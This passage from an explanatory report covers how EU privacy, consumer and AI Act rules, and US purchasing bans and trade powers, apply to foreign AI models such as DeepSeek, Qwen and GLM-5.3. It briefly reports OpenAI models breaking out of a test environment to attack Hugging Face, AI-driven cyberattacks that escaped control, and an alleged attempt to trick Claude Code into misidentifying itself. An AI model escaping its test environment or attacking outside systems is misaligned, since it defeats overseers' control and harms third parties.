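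On 27 June, Kamp turned to two companies she could reach, Apple and Google, and notified them that the DeepSeek app was illegal content in Germany. She did so under Article 16 of the DSA, which lets anyone notify an online host of illegal content and requires the host to review the notice and decide what to do.

Both companies refused to remove it. Kamp planned to file a formal complaint with them under Article 20 of the DSA, and then possibly seek out-of-court dispute settlement, according to her office's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025* of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit. So at the end of 2025, German users could still get DeepSeek through both companies' stores and on the web.

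A notice under Article 16 is not an order, and Apple and Google may have had good reason to hesitate. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that Berlin's approach would make app stores judge complicated privacy disputes, and that a non-binding notice could make an app illegal in one EU country while it remains available in another. It also argues that the GDPR's rules on transfers do not apply to DeepSeek.

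Much depends on what counts as a transfer. Under guidelines from the EU's privacy authorities, a person who gives data directly to a foreign company is not making one, so the woman in Turin does not make a transfer when she uploads her blood test to DeepSeek. Berlin's regulator argues that DeepSeek itself makes a transfer when it passes users' data to other companies in China that process it on its behalf. Italy's regulator avoided this dispute by basing its order on the security rules instead.

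Removing an app from the stores mostly affects people who haven't tried it yet. Even if Apple and Google had agreed, the website would have stayed open, and the app would probably have kept working on phones that already had it, as it did in South Korea.

### ChatGPT, Replika and Grok

Italy's privacy authority had treated American chatbots in much the same way. In February 2023, it ordered Luka, the Californian company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because Replika had no real age check. The following month, it gave OpenAI a similar order over ChatGPT, saying that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages.

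OpenAI had no European office at the time, though it had appointed a representative. It blocked access from Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a request that users confirm their age. OpenAI did more to comply with its Italian order than DeepSeek did with its own, because OpenAI closed its website to Italian users.

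The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. By then, the 2023 changes had been in place for Italian users for almost three years. The authority also fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and found that Replika's new age check still had serious weaknesses.

A chatbot can also harm people who do not use it. Around the start of 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X used Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Many of the victims had never used Grok, so better privacy notices or warnings for its users would not have protected them.

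X restricted the feature in January, while some countries outside Europe blocked Grok altogether. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them. Ireland's privacy authority opened another under the GDPR in February.

European regulators had more leverage over X than over DeepSeek. Unlike DeepSeek, X runs its European business through an Irish company and has enough European users to fall under the strictest part of the DSA, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Grok was also part of a social network that the DSA already covered, so nobody had to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine.

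### Does origin or legal presence explain the outcomes?

A fair comparison has to separate a company's home country from its presence in the EU. Two companies that don't run chatbots provide some of the missing combinations: TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app with an Irish subsidiary, and Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no European office.

| Company | Home country | Presence in the EU at the time | Response to European authorities |
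|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | None | Denied that the GDPR applied and refused Berlin's demands, but agreed to Italian warnings |
| Clearview AI | United States | None | Denied that the GDPR applied |
| OpenAI in 2023 | United States | A representative but no office | Closed ChatGPT in Italy, made changes and returned |
| TikTok | China (parent company) | Irish company | Challenged a €530 million fine in the Irish courts |
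| X and xAI | United States | Irish company for X | Restricted the image feature, and X came under EU and Irish investigation |

What regulators can enforce depends more on a company's legal presence than on its country of origin. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and Clearview, which is American, both argued that they did no business in the EU and that its privacy law did not apply to them. Several European authorities fined Clearview, and in 2023 France fined it another €5.2 million because it had not shown that it was complying with an earlier order. Berlin's reason for not fining DeepSeek would apply to Clearview too, since American courts do not normally enforce other countries' fines.

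In 2025, Ireland's privacy authority fined TikTok €530 million, largely over transfers of European users' data to China. The authority's concern about Chinese law was similar to Kamp's, but it was dealing with a company in Dublin that had assets to protect and took the dispute to an Irish court instead of ignoring it.

Companies without a local office sometimes cooperate with regulators, so presence does not explain everything. DeepSeek negotiated with the South Korean commission and with AGCM, though neither could easily have forced it to pay a fine. It may have done so because their requests were fairly easy to meet, such as translating documents, adding warnings and stopping one flow of data. The Berlin regulator asked it to stop sending data to China, which might have required a separate service for Germany. DeepSeek may also have learned from its first weeks abroad that it was better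 to talk to regulators. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart.

A chatbot's country of origin matters most in the EU's rules on transferring personal data abroad, which judge the destination country as well as the company. The EU's top court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States because American law gave the authorities too much access to Europeans' data. In July 2023, the European Commission approved transfers to American companies that join a data-protection scheme, and the United States set up a special court to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. China has no comparable agreement with the EU. A Chinese company can't make up for this by improving its age checks and privacy policy, because it has no power to create a court in China where European users could challenge the state.

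### Can users get compensation?

Regulators can change how a service works, but a harmed user may want money. The GDPR lets people sue for compensation where they live, and EU jurisdiction rules generally let consumers sue a foreign business at home if it targets their country. A user who wins can collect from the company's assets in the EU. If it has none there, the user may have to ask a court in China or the United States to recognise the judgment, which could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

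New EU rules on defective products will help in some cases. They treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The rules cover injury, damage to property and the loss of some data, but not privacy breaches alone. A chatbot that people use directly on a foreign website may have no importer, so the rules are likely to be more useful for claims over a European product that contains a foreign model.

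### Why these tools do not reach a model at home

If the woman in Turin instead runs an open-weight DeepSeek model on her own computer, her blood test results stay there, and the Berlin commissioner's main complaint no longer applies. The GDPR does not apply to what she does with her own data for purely personal reasons.

She also loses most of the protection that regulators won. The Italian warnings and terms of use are on DeepSeek's website, not in the downloaded file. South Korea's age check happens at registration, which a twelve-year-old running the model at home doesn't need. DeepSeek's promise to AGCM to reduce hallucinations through better training is the only one that concerns the model itself, and it affects only later versions, not the copy she already has.

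People whose personal data was used to train a model may still have rights against its developer, but these rights are hard to exercise once the weights are public. According to Berlin's annual report, it may be impossible to delete a person's data from a language model without deleting or retraining the whole model. After an open release, every copy would have to be deleted or retrained.

If a business runs the model, regulators can hold that business responsible. A clinic in Turin that used the same weights to explain blood tests would have to protect its patients' data under the GDPR, and AGCM could act against the clinic if it misled them. The clinic would have the same duties if it used an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

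## How does the EU AI Act reach models built outside the EU?

The privacy and consumer laws that regulators used against DeepSeek mostly bind whoever runs a chatbot. The EU's AI Act also puts duties on the company that developed the chatbot's underlying model, wherever that company is based. These duties apply to free downloads as well as paid services and are much stricter for the most powerful models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and demand that they take a model off the European market.

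### Which developers the Act covers

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, which are the finished products built on them. DeepSeek V4-Pro is a general-purpose AI model because it can do many different tasks and developers can build it into many products. DeepSeek's chatbot is an AI system.

Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider is outside the EU. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, calls this a key concept for working out when the Act applies. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge".

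The Commission published guidelines on these terms in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). Under them, a developer can place a model on the market by offering it through an API, as a public download or inside its own app. If Moonshot let Europeans use Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July 2026, it placed the model on the EU market then, before it published the weights.

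A hobbyist who uploads an altered copy of Qwen may fall outside the Act, because the upload may not be a commercial activity. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and most testing that a company does before release.

A developer might try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe in its licence. If the exclusion is clear and a European company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat the European company as the model's provider. That company may then have to document training it had no part in.

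The Act reaches further for AI systems than for general-purpose models. A consultancy in India that uses a chatbot to write reports for a client in Spain can be covered, because people in the EU use the output. Importers and distributors of foreign systems also have duties, but Freshfields notes that these roles do not exist for general-purpose models. A European cloud company that offers Qwen therefore has no importer's duty to check Alibaba's paperwork first.

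### What foreign developers must do

*Article 53* of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and show it to the authorities on request. They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

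The Act imposes safety duties only on models with what it calls systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities are so advanced that they could cause serious harm across the EU. Ordinary models don't have to pass a safety test. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

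| Duty | Model without an open-source licence | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

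*Article 54* requires a provider outside the EU to appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

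This gives the Commission an address to write to, which Italy's competition authority lacked when it spent months trying to reach DeepSeek. But the Commission still has no money to seize, because the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, and the representative may be a small compliance firm with no stake in the provider's business.

### The open-source exemption

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research, or that require large companies to get separate permission. DeepSeek's terms for R1, which allow almost any use, should qualify. Meta's Llama licences probably do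 not, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to ask Meta for permission.

The exemption makes some sense for ordinary models, because people who have the weights can test the model themselves and depend less on the developer's paperwork. But they can't tell from the weights what text the developer trained it on, so the copyright policy and training summary are still required.

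The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because nobody can reliably fix every copy of a dangerous model after an open release, even though anyone can examine it. According to the Act's preamble, compliance measures may be harder to carry out once an open-source model is public. The Commission therefore wants to hear about such models while their developers can still change them.

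The developers of many small Chinese open models have only two duties and no representative in Europe. This may be acceptable for a model that fits on a phone, but the Commission may then not know whom to contact if one causes problems.

A separate exemption for open-source AI systems is also limited. It does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or the Act's transparency rules. A company that publishes its chatbot's code, for example, must still tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

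### The 10^25 threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, counting each addition or multiplication as one. Researchers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and the other four are used to calculate how to adjust the weights. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters active for that token count. Kimi K3's total size is therefore not enough to determine whether it crosses the compute threshold.

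A model with 40 billion active parameters needs 6 × 40 billion = 240 billion operations per token. It reaches the threshold after:

10^25 ÷ (2.4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13 tokens, or about 42 trillion

DeepSeek reports that its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was initially trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the Act's threshold of 10^25.

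Further training counts too, as does computation used to generate training data. Suppose a company trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^24 operations. The company then uses the model to generate 10 trillion tokens of answers and trains it on all of them. Generating the answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 0.8 × 10^24, and training on them takes another 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 10.4 × 10^24, just over the threshold of 10^25.

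A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The system depends heavily on honest reporting, because anyone can count the parameters in a published model but not the tokens used to train it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Checking will be particularly difficult if the records are in China and the developer won't share them.

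The amount of computation used to train a model is also an imperfect measure of its danger. Further training alone made Z.ai's GLM-5.3 much better at hacking. A developer could use similar specialised training to make a small model dangerous with far fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations.

The Commission can therefore designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the number of users, how easily the model scales and which tools it can use, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). In later guidance on AI agents, the Commission added that a model's autonomy could be decisive. The provider can challenge a designation, so the process could easily take longer than the gap between a Chinese model's announcement and the release of its weights.

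### When a European company becomes the provider

Many European companies adapt foreign models for their own products. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the altered model if its changes take more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A third of the computation used to train the 40-billion-parameter model above, before its extra practice, is 2.4 × 10^24 operations, enough to train it on another 10 trillion tokens. If the law firm in Lyon adapted the model with a billion tokens of old client letters, it would use one ten-thousandth of that amount and would remain a deployer, a business that uses AI in its own work.

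Companies often don't know how much computation the original developer used. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the threshold for a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes. If the altered model has systemic risk, the company takes on the full set of duties.

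The one-third rule protects small companies from having to explain a Chinese laboratory's work. Its weakness is that removing a model's refusals takes very little computation. Someone who stripped GLM-5.3's safeguards and published the result would almost certainly stay far below the threshold, even though the change could be more useful to criminals than months of ordinary training.

A European company that sells a product containing a foreign model is still the provider of an AI system. It must follow the Act's transparency rules, and may have many more duties if its product falls into a high-risk category such as recruitment.

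### When the duties and powers began

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began, so DeepSeek still has time for V3 and R1. Moonshot and Z.ai have no such grace period for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which they released in 2026.

The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act delayed most rules for high-risk systems. They now begin in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

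The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from a provider.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access they need.
- Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
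- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access.

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its first tool of choice for enforcing the AI Act in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its AI Act help site. *Article 93* of the Act also lets the Commission make a provider's promises legally binding and close the matter. Italy's competition authority settled with DeepSeek in a similar way.

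Evaluation is the only one of the Commission's powers that works better on open-weight models than on closed ones. The Commission's experts can download GLM-5.3 and attack it without asking Z.ai, as American and Japanese testers did. For a closed model, they need the developer to give them access. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both.

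#### What a fine would mean for Z.ai

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies only when turnover exceeds €500 million. Z.ai had revenue of about $105 million in 2025, and 3% of that is about $3.15 million, so its maximum fine is €15 million. That is more than 14% of its revenue, as long as a euro is worth at least a dollar. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, but that is only 3% of its turnover.

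In theory, then, the rule is a greater threat to a small foreign laboratory than to a large American company, but the Commission would have to collect the fine. If Z.ai had no assets in the EU and refused to pay, the Commission would face the same problem that stopped Berlin's privacy commissioner from fining DeepSeek.

### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent requests for information to providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for providers, so he was in a position to know. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen revealed the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some published accounts give September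 as the date because they refer to the Commission's confirmation of the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, which TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) recounts.

Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how they would stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored a model after release. Preventing theft matters much less for a company that plans to publish its weights.

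More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required training summary or answered its informal questions. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

The Commission has not published the list of companies that received requests, so it is not publicly known whether any Chinese provider was among them. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* describes the recipients as companies "worldwide". Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. That description could easily fit Chinese developers, but also many others.

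The Commission has been more open about its dealings with American companies, which were the first foreign developers to face close public scrutiny under the Act. In October, it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By late November, it had asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

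Those incidents also exposed a gap in the Act. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether it applied when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not meant its test to reach the real world.

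#### Who signed the code of practice

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

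A company that doesn't sign the code of practice has the same legal duties, but must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The AI Office will probably ask it more questions. Not signing does not prove that a company's model is less safe, and the choice is not unique to Chinese companies, since Meta also refused.

The EU has a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. According to 张 (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, about 190 organisations had signed it by early August 2026, including Meta but none of the Chinese model developers. Lenovo was the only Chinese company 张 found on the list. 张 argues that signing could help Chinese developers sell in Europe but might draw attention from the Chinese government, which was considering limits on exports of advanced models.

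#### A small enforcement team

The Commission's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Two months later, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The staff have to supervise the American developers, several Chinese ones and Mistral, and study each new release.

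European companies that build on someone else's model can report a provider to the AI Office for withholding required information, and providers' own staff can report violations in confidence, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. For example, a Spanish travel agency that could not get basic documentation for a foreign model could complain to the AI Office. The whistleblower channel may be less useful in China, where staff could face serious consequences for sending a company's secrets to a foreign government.

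National authorities, which supervise many of the products that contain these models, have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, 高 reports. The deadline was August 2025.

### Could the Commission recall published weights?

Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models "in extreme cases". OpenAI could carry out a recall quickly by cutting off European accounts, although some users would try to get around the block.

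A recall of GLM-5.3 would be much harder. The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as getting a product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Z.ai can't do any of these to a copy on someone else's computer. The Commission could ask Z.ai to delete its download page, block Europeans from its hosted service and tell its business customers to stop using the model. These steps would reduce the supply of new copies, especially to companies that want updates and support. They would not affect the compressed versions and derivatives that other developers had already uploaded, though authorities could separately pressure the websites that host them.

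Article 93 is also addressed to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to order a clinic in Turin to delete the weights from its server. Other authorities might be able to act against the clinic if they found it and its use of the model broke a different rule.

The Commission therefore has its best chance to act before the weights come out. With GLM-5.3, it had about three weeks at most. In that time, a team of about 40 people would have had to get information from Z.ai in Beijing, test the model, decide that it posed a serious risk and persuade the company to wait. The duty to notify the Commission when a model is going to cross the threshold could give it more warning, but only if the developer complies.

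Developers with more business in Europe may be more likely to obey the Act. Siemens, the German industrial company, has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Alibaba's Qwen model into its product-management software, according to 张. Alibaba would put that kind of contract at risk if it defied the European Commission. A laboratory that publishes its model weights and earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose.

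## How does the United States treat Chinese models?

No federal law stops ordinary American companies or individuals from using a Chinese model. The bans in force in December 2026 apply to parts of government and their contractors, and most name only DeepSeek. For example, a software firm in Texas can run Qwen on its own machines without breaking any of these bans.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The federal government has mostly dealt with Chinese models through purchasing rules, trade powers and accusations of theft, all of which depend more on who made a model than on how safe it is.

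| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, section 1532 | Law | The Pentagon and its contractors | Any AI from DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer |
| Defence act, section 6604 | Law | Intelligence agencies and their contractors | The DeepSeek app or service |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | In force | The Pentagon as a buyer | 188 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu |
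| State device bans | In force in Texas, New York, Virginia and other states | State employees | Mainly the DeepSeek app |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Federal agencies | AI from foreign adversaries |
| Senator Hawley's bill | Bill | Everyone in the United States | All AI developed in China |
| House committees' plan | Recommendation | Federal agencies, contractors and some infrastructure operators | All Chinese-developed models |

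### Government devices and contracts

The two federal bans are in the annual defence act that became law in December 2025. The first, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the defence secretary 30 days to order the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's systems. The term means any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. It also includes AI from companies that High Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20% of.

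This definition covers the weights as well as the app, so a Pentagon office may not run DeepSeek V4-Pro even on a server in Virginia that sends nothing to China. Contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI on Pentagon contracts, but they can use it for other customers. The secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing, military operations and mission-critical work.

Section 1532 is much weaker on other Chinese developers. It only requires the secretary to "consider" issuing guidance to remove their AI, and only where he decides that it poses a national security risk. If he issues that guidance, it binds contractors too.

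The statute uses a separate term for companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and does not ban their AI outright, but some summaries make the ban sound broader. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a prohibition that extends to systems from those countries, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* includes companies from them in its definition of banned AI. Contractors may follow the broader reading anyway, because a false certificate of compliance can lead to a lawsuit and Freshfields expects that they will have to provide one.

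The second ban, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, requires the director of national intelligence to write standards for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. It covers only "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", so it might not apply to an agency that installed only the model's weights on its own machines. However, nine of the 18 intelligence agencies belong to the Pentagon and would still have to obey section 1532.

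In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 188 companies, and that Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. The Pentagon may no longer sign contracts with listed companies. The listing does not ban the use of Alibaba's Qwen models, but it makes Alibaba one of the companies whose AI the defense secretary must consider removing.

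Texas was the first state to act, when Governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek's app from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release of R1. New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. Virginia's order forbids state employees to use the app on state devices and networks. These orders address the worry that the app sends data to China, but they are less clear about whether a state agency could run DeepSeek's weights on an American server.

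No statute bans Chinese models across all civilian federal agencies. NASA and some other agencies told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek, but those were internal decisions.

### Three trade powers

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, has been on it since January 2025. The listing makes it harder for the company to buy American chips, but it does not stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.3, because a download brings software into the country and sends nothing controlled out. People downloaded the model about 410,000 times in a month while Z.ai was on the list.

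Z.ai's case shows that listing a laboratory does not effectively block American access to its technology, contrary to the claim in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. A listing can still put customers off, and an American company might need a licence to send unpublished technical information to a listed developer.

The department's supply-chain rules come closer to a ban. Based on a 2019 executive order, they let the department block transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, including installing and using a product, if it finds an unacceptable security risk. In June 2024, the department used these rules against the Russian company Kaspersky. It stopped new American sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software within a month and updates to existing copies about two months later. People who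 kept the old software faced no penalty.

A similar order against Qwen could bar American websites from hosting its weights and American companies from building them into products. But a downloaded model keeps working without updates, unlike antivirus software, which soon loses its value. The department would also have to decide how much a company must change Chinese weights before the resulting model no longer counts as Chinese.

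Treasury sanctions are the harshest of the three. They can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. If Moonshot were sanctioned, American customers would have to stop paying for its API, and American clouds would probably stop offering its models. Sanctions might not stop free downloads, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most sanctions, exempts "information or informational materials", such as books and films. Courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Whether the exemption covers published model weights is untested. The supply-chain rules rest on the same act and could face the same objection.

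By December 2026, the government had used only one of these three powers, the Entity List, against a leading developer of Chinese open models, and that listing did not restrict the use of the models. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not listed any developer over distillation, despite two months of speculation.

### Proposals for wider restrictions

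Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest ban in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. The bill makes no exception for a model that runs offline or passes a safety test, so under it a student could break the law by downloading Qwen.

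OpenAI made a narrower request that March, in its advice to the White House on a national AI plan. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, OpenAI proposed a ban on Chinese "models that violate user privacy and create security risks", including the risk of intellectual-property theft. It is unclear from the wording whether the ban would cover every Chinese model or only those that do these things. A copy of Alibaba's Qwen running on a user's own laptop sends no data to Alibaba, so the privacy complaint would not apply to it. OpenAI would have gained customers from a ban.

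That spring, the Cato Institute wrote that neither proposal had clear momentum. Lawmakers then turned to the government's own purchases. In June 2025, Republican Rick Scott and Democrat Gary Peters introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* in the Senate. It would require a federal purchasing council to list AI developed by foreign adversaries.

Summaries of the House version differ on how agencies would have to treat listed AI. Digital Policy Alert's *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives* describes a ban on buying or using it, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* describes a duty to review it and consider removing it, which would leave agencies far more discretion. The House bill was still in committee a year after its introduction.

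Officials in the Trump administration had meanwhile looked at several ways to discourage private use. ChinaTechNews reports four that Axios uncovered in July 2026:

- The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office had considered warning businesses about Chinese models.
- An executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them.
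- Commerce officials had circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

The hosting order would have applied to companies within easy reach of American courts, such as cloud providers. But no host can guarantee that a model has no backdoor, because no test can rule one out. Faced with unlimited liability, many hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models, so the order could have worked much like a ban.

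These ideas stalled because other officials worried they would harm innovation. Several of those officials had left by July, and the administration had come to prefer purchasing rules, the threat of listings and public warnings. One of Axios' sources called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

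### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning that was mainly about copying. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on the outputs of American models without permission.

Anthropic had made the same accusation in February, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, and the White House followed in April. In July, White House science director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Anthropic's Fable model.

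According to the advisory, the six companies collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. American developers block or restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If one route closed, their software switched to another. They particularly wanted the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training a new model than the answer alone.

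The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list of those models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside their own dates. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published under a permissive licence, so Moonshot needed no fraudulent account to use it. These problems do not refute the broader accusation, but they make the lists a poor guide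 to what each Chinese model was trained on.

DeepSeek had already answered part of the charge during the peer review of its R1 paper, published in September 2025. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying base model contained text generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. This reply covers only DeepSeek's R1 and does not address the later campaigns.

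#### Why copying is a separate complaint

Unauthorised distillation mainly harms the company whose model someone copies. It may break that company's terms of use and let a rival avoid much of the cost of research. A restaurant that uses Kimi K3 to handle bookings faces no extra danger because Moonshot learned from Claude. The restaurant would be at risk if the model were easy to hijack, even if Moonshot had developed everything itself.

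The remedies also differ, because the measures against copying do not protect people who use a Chinese model. The agencies advised American laboratories to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers could hurt ordinary customers of an American model if its developer mistook them for copiers. Anthropic took a different approach in October by limiting users' ability to edit the conversation history, which Zhou says makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

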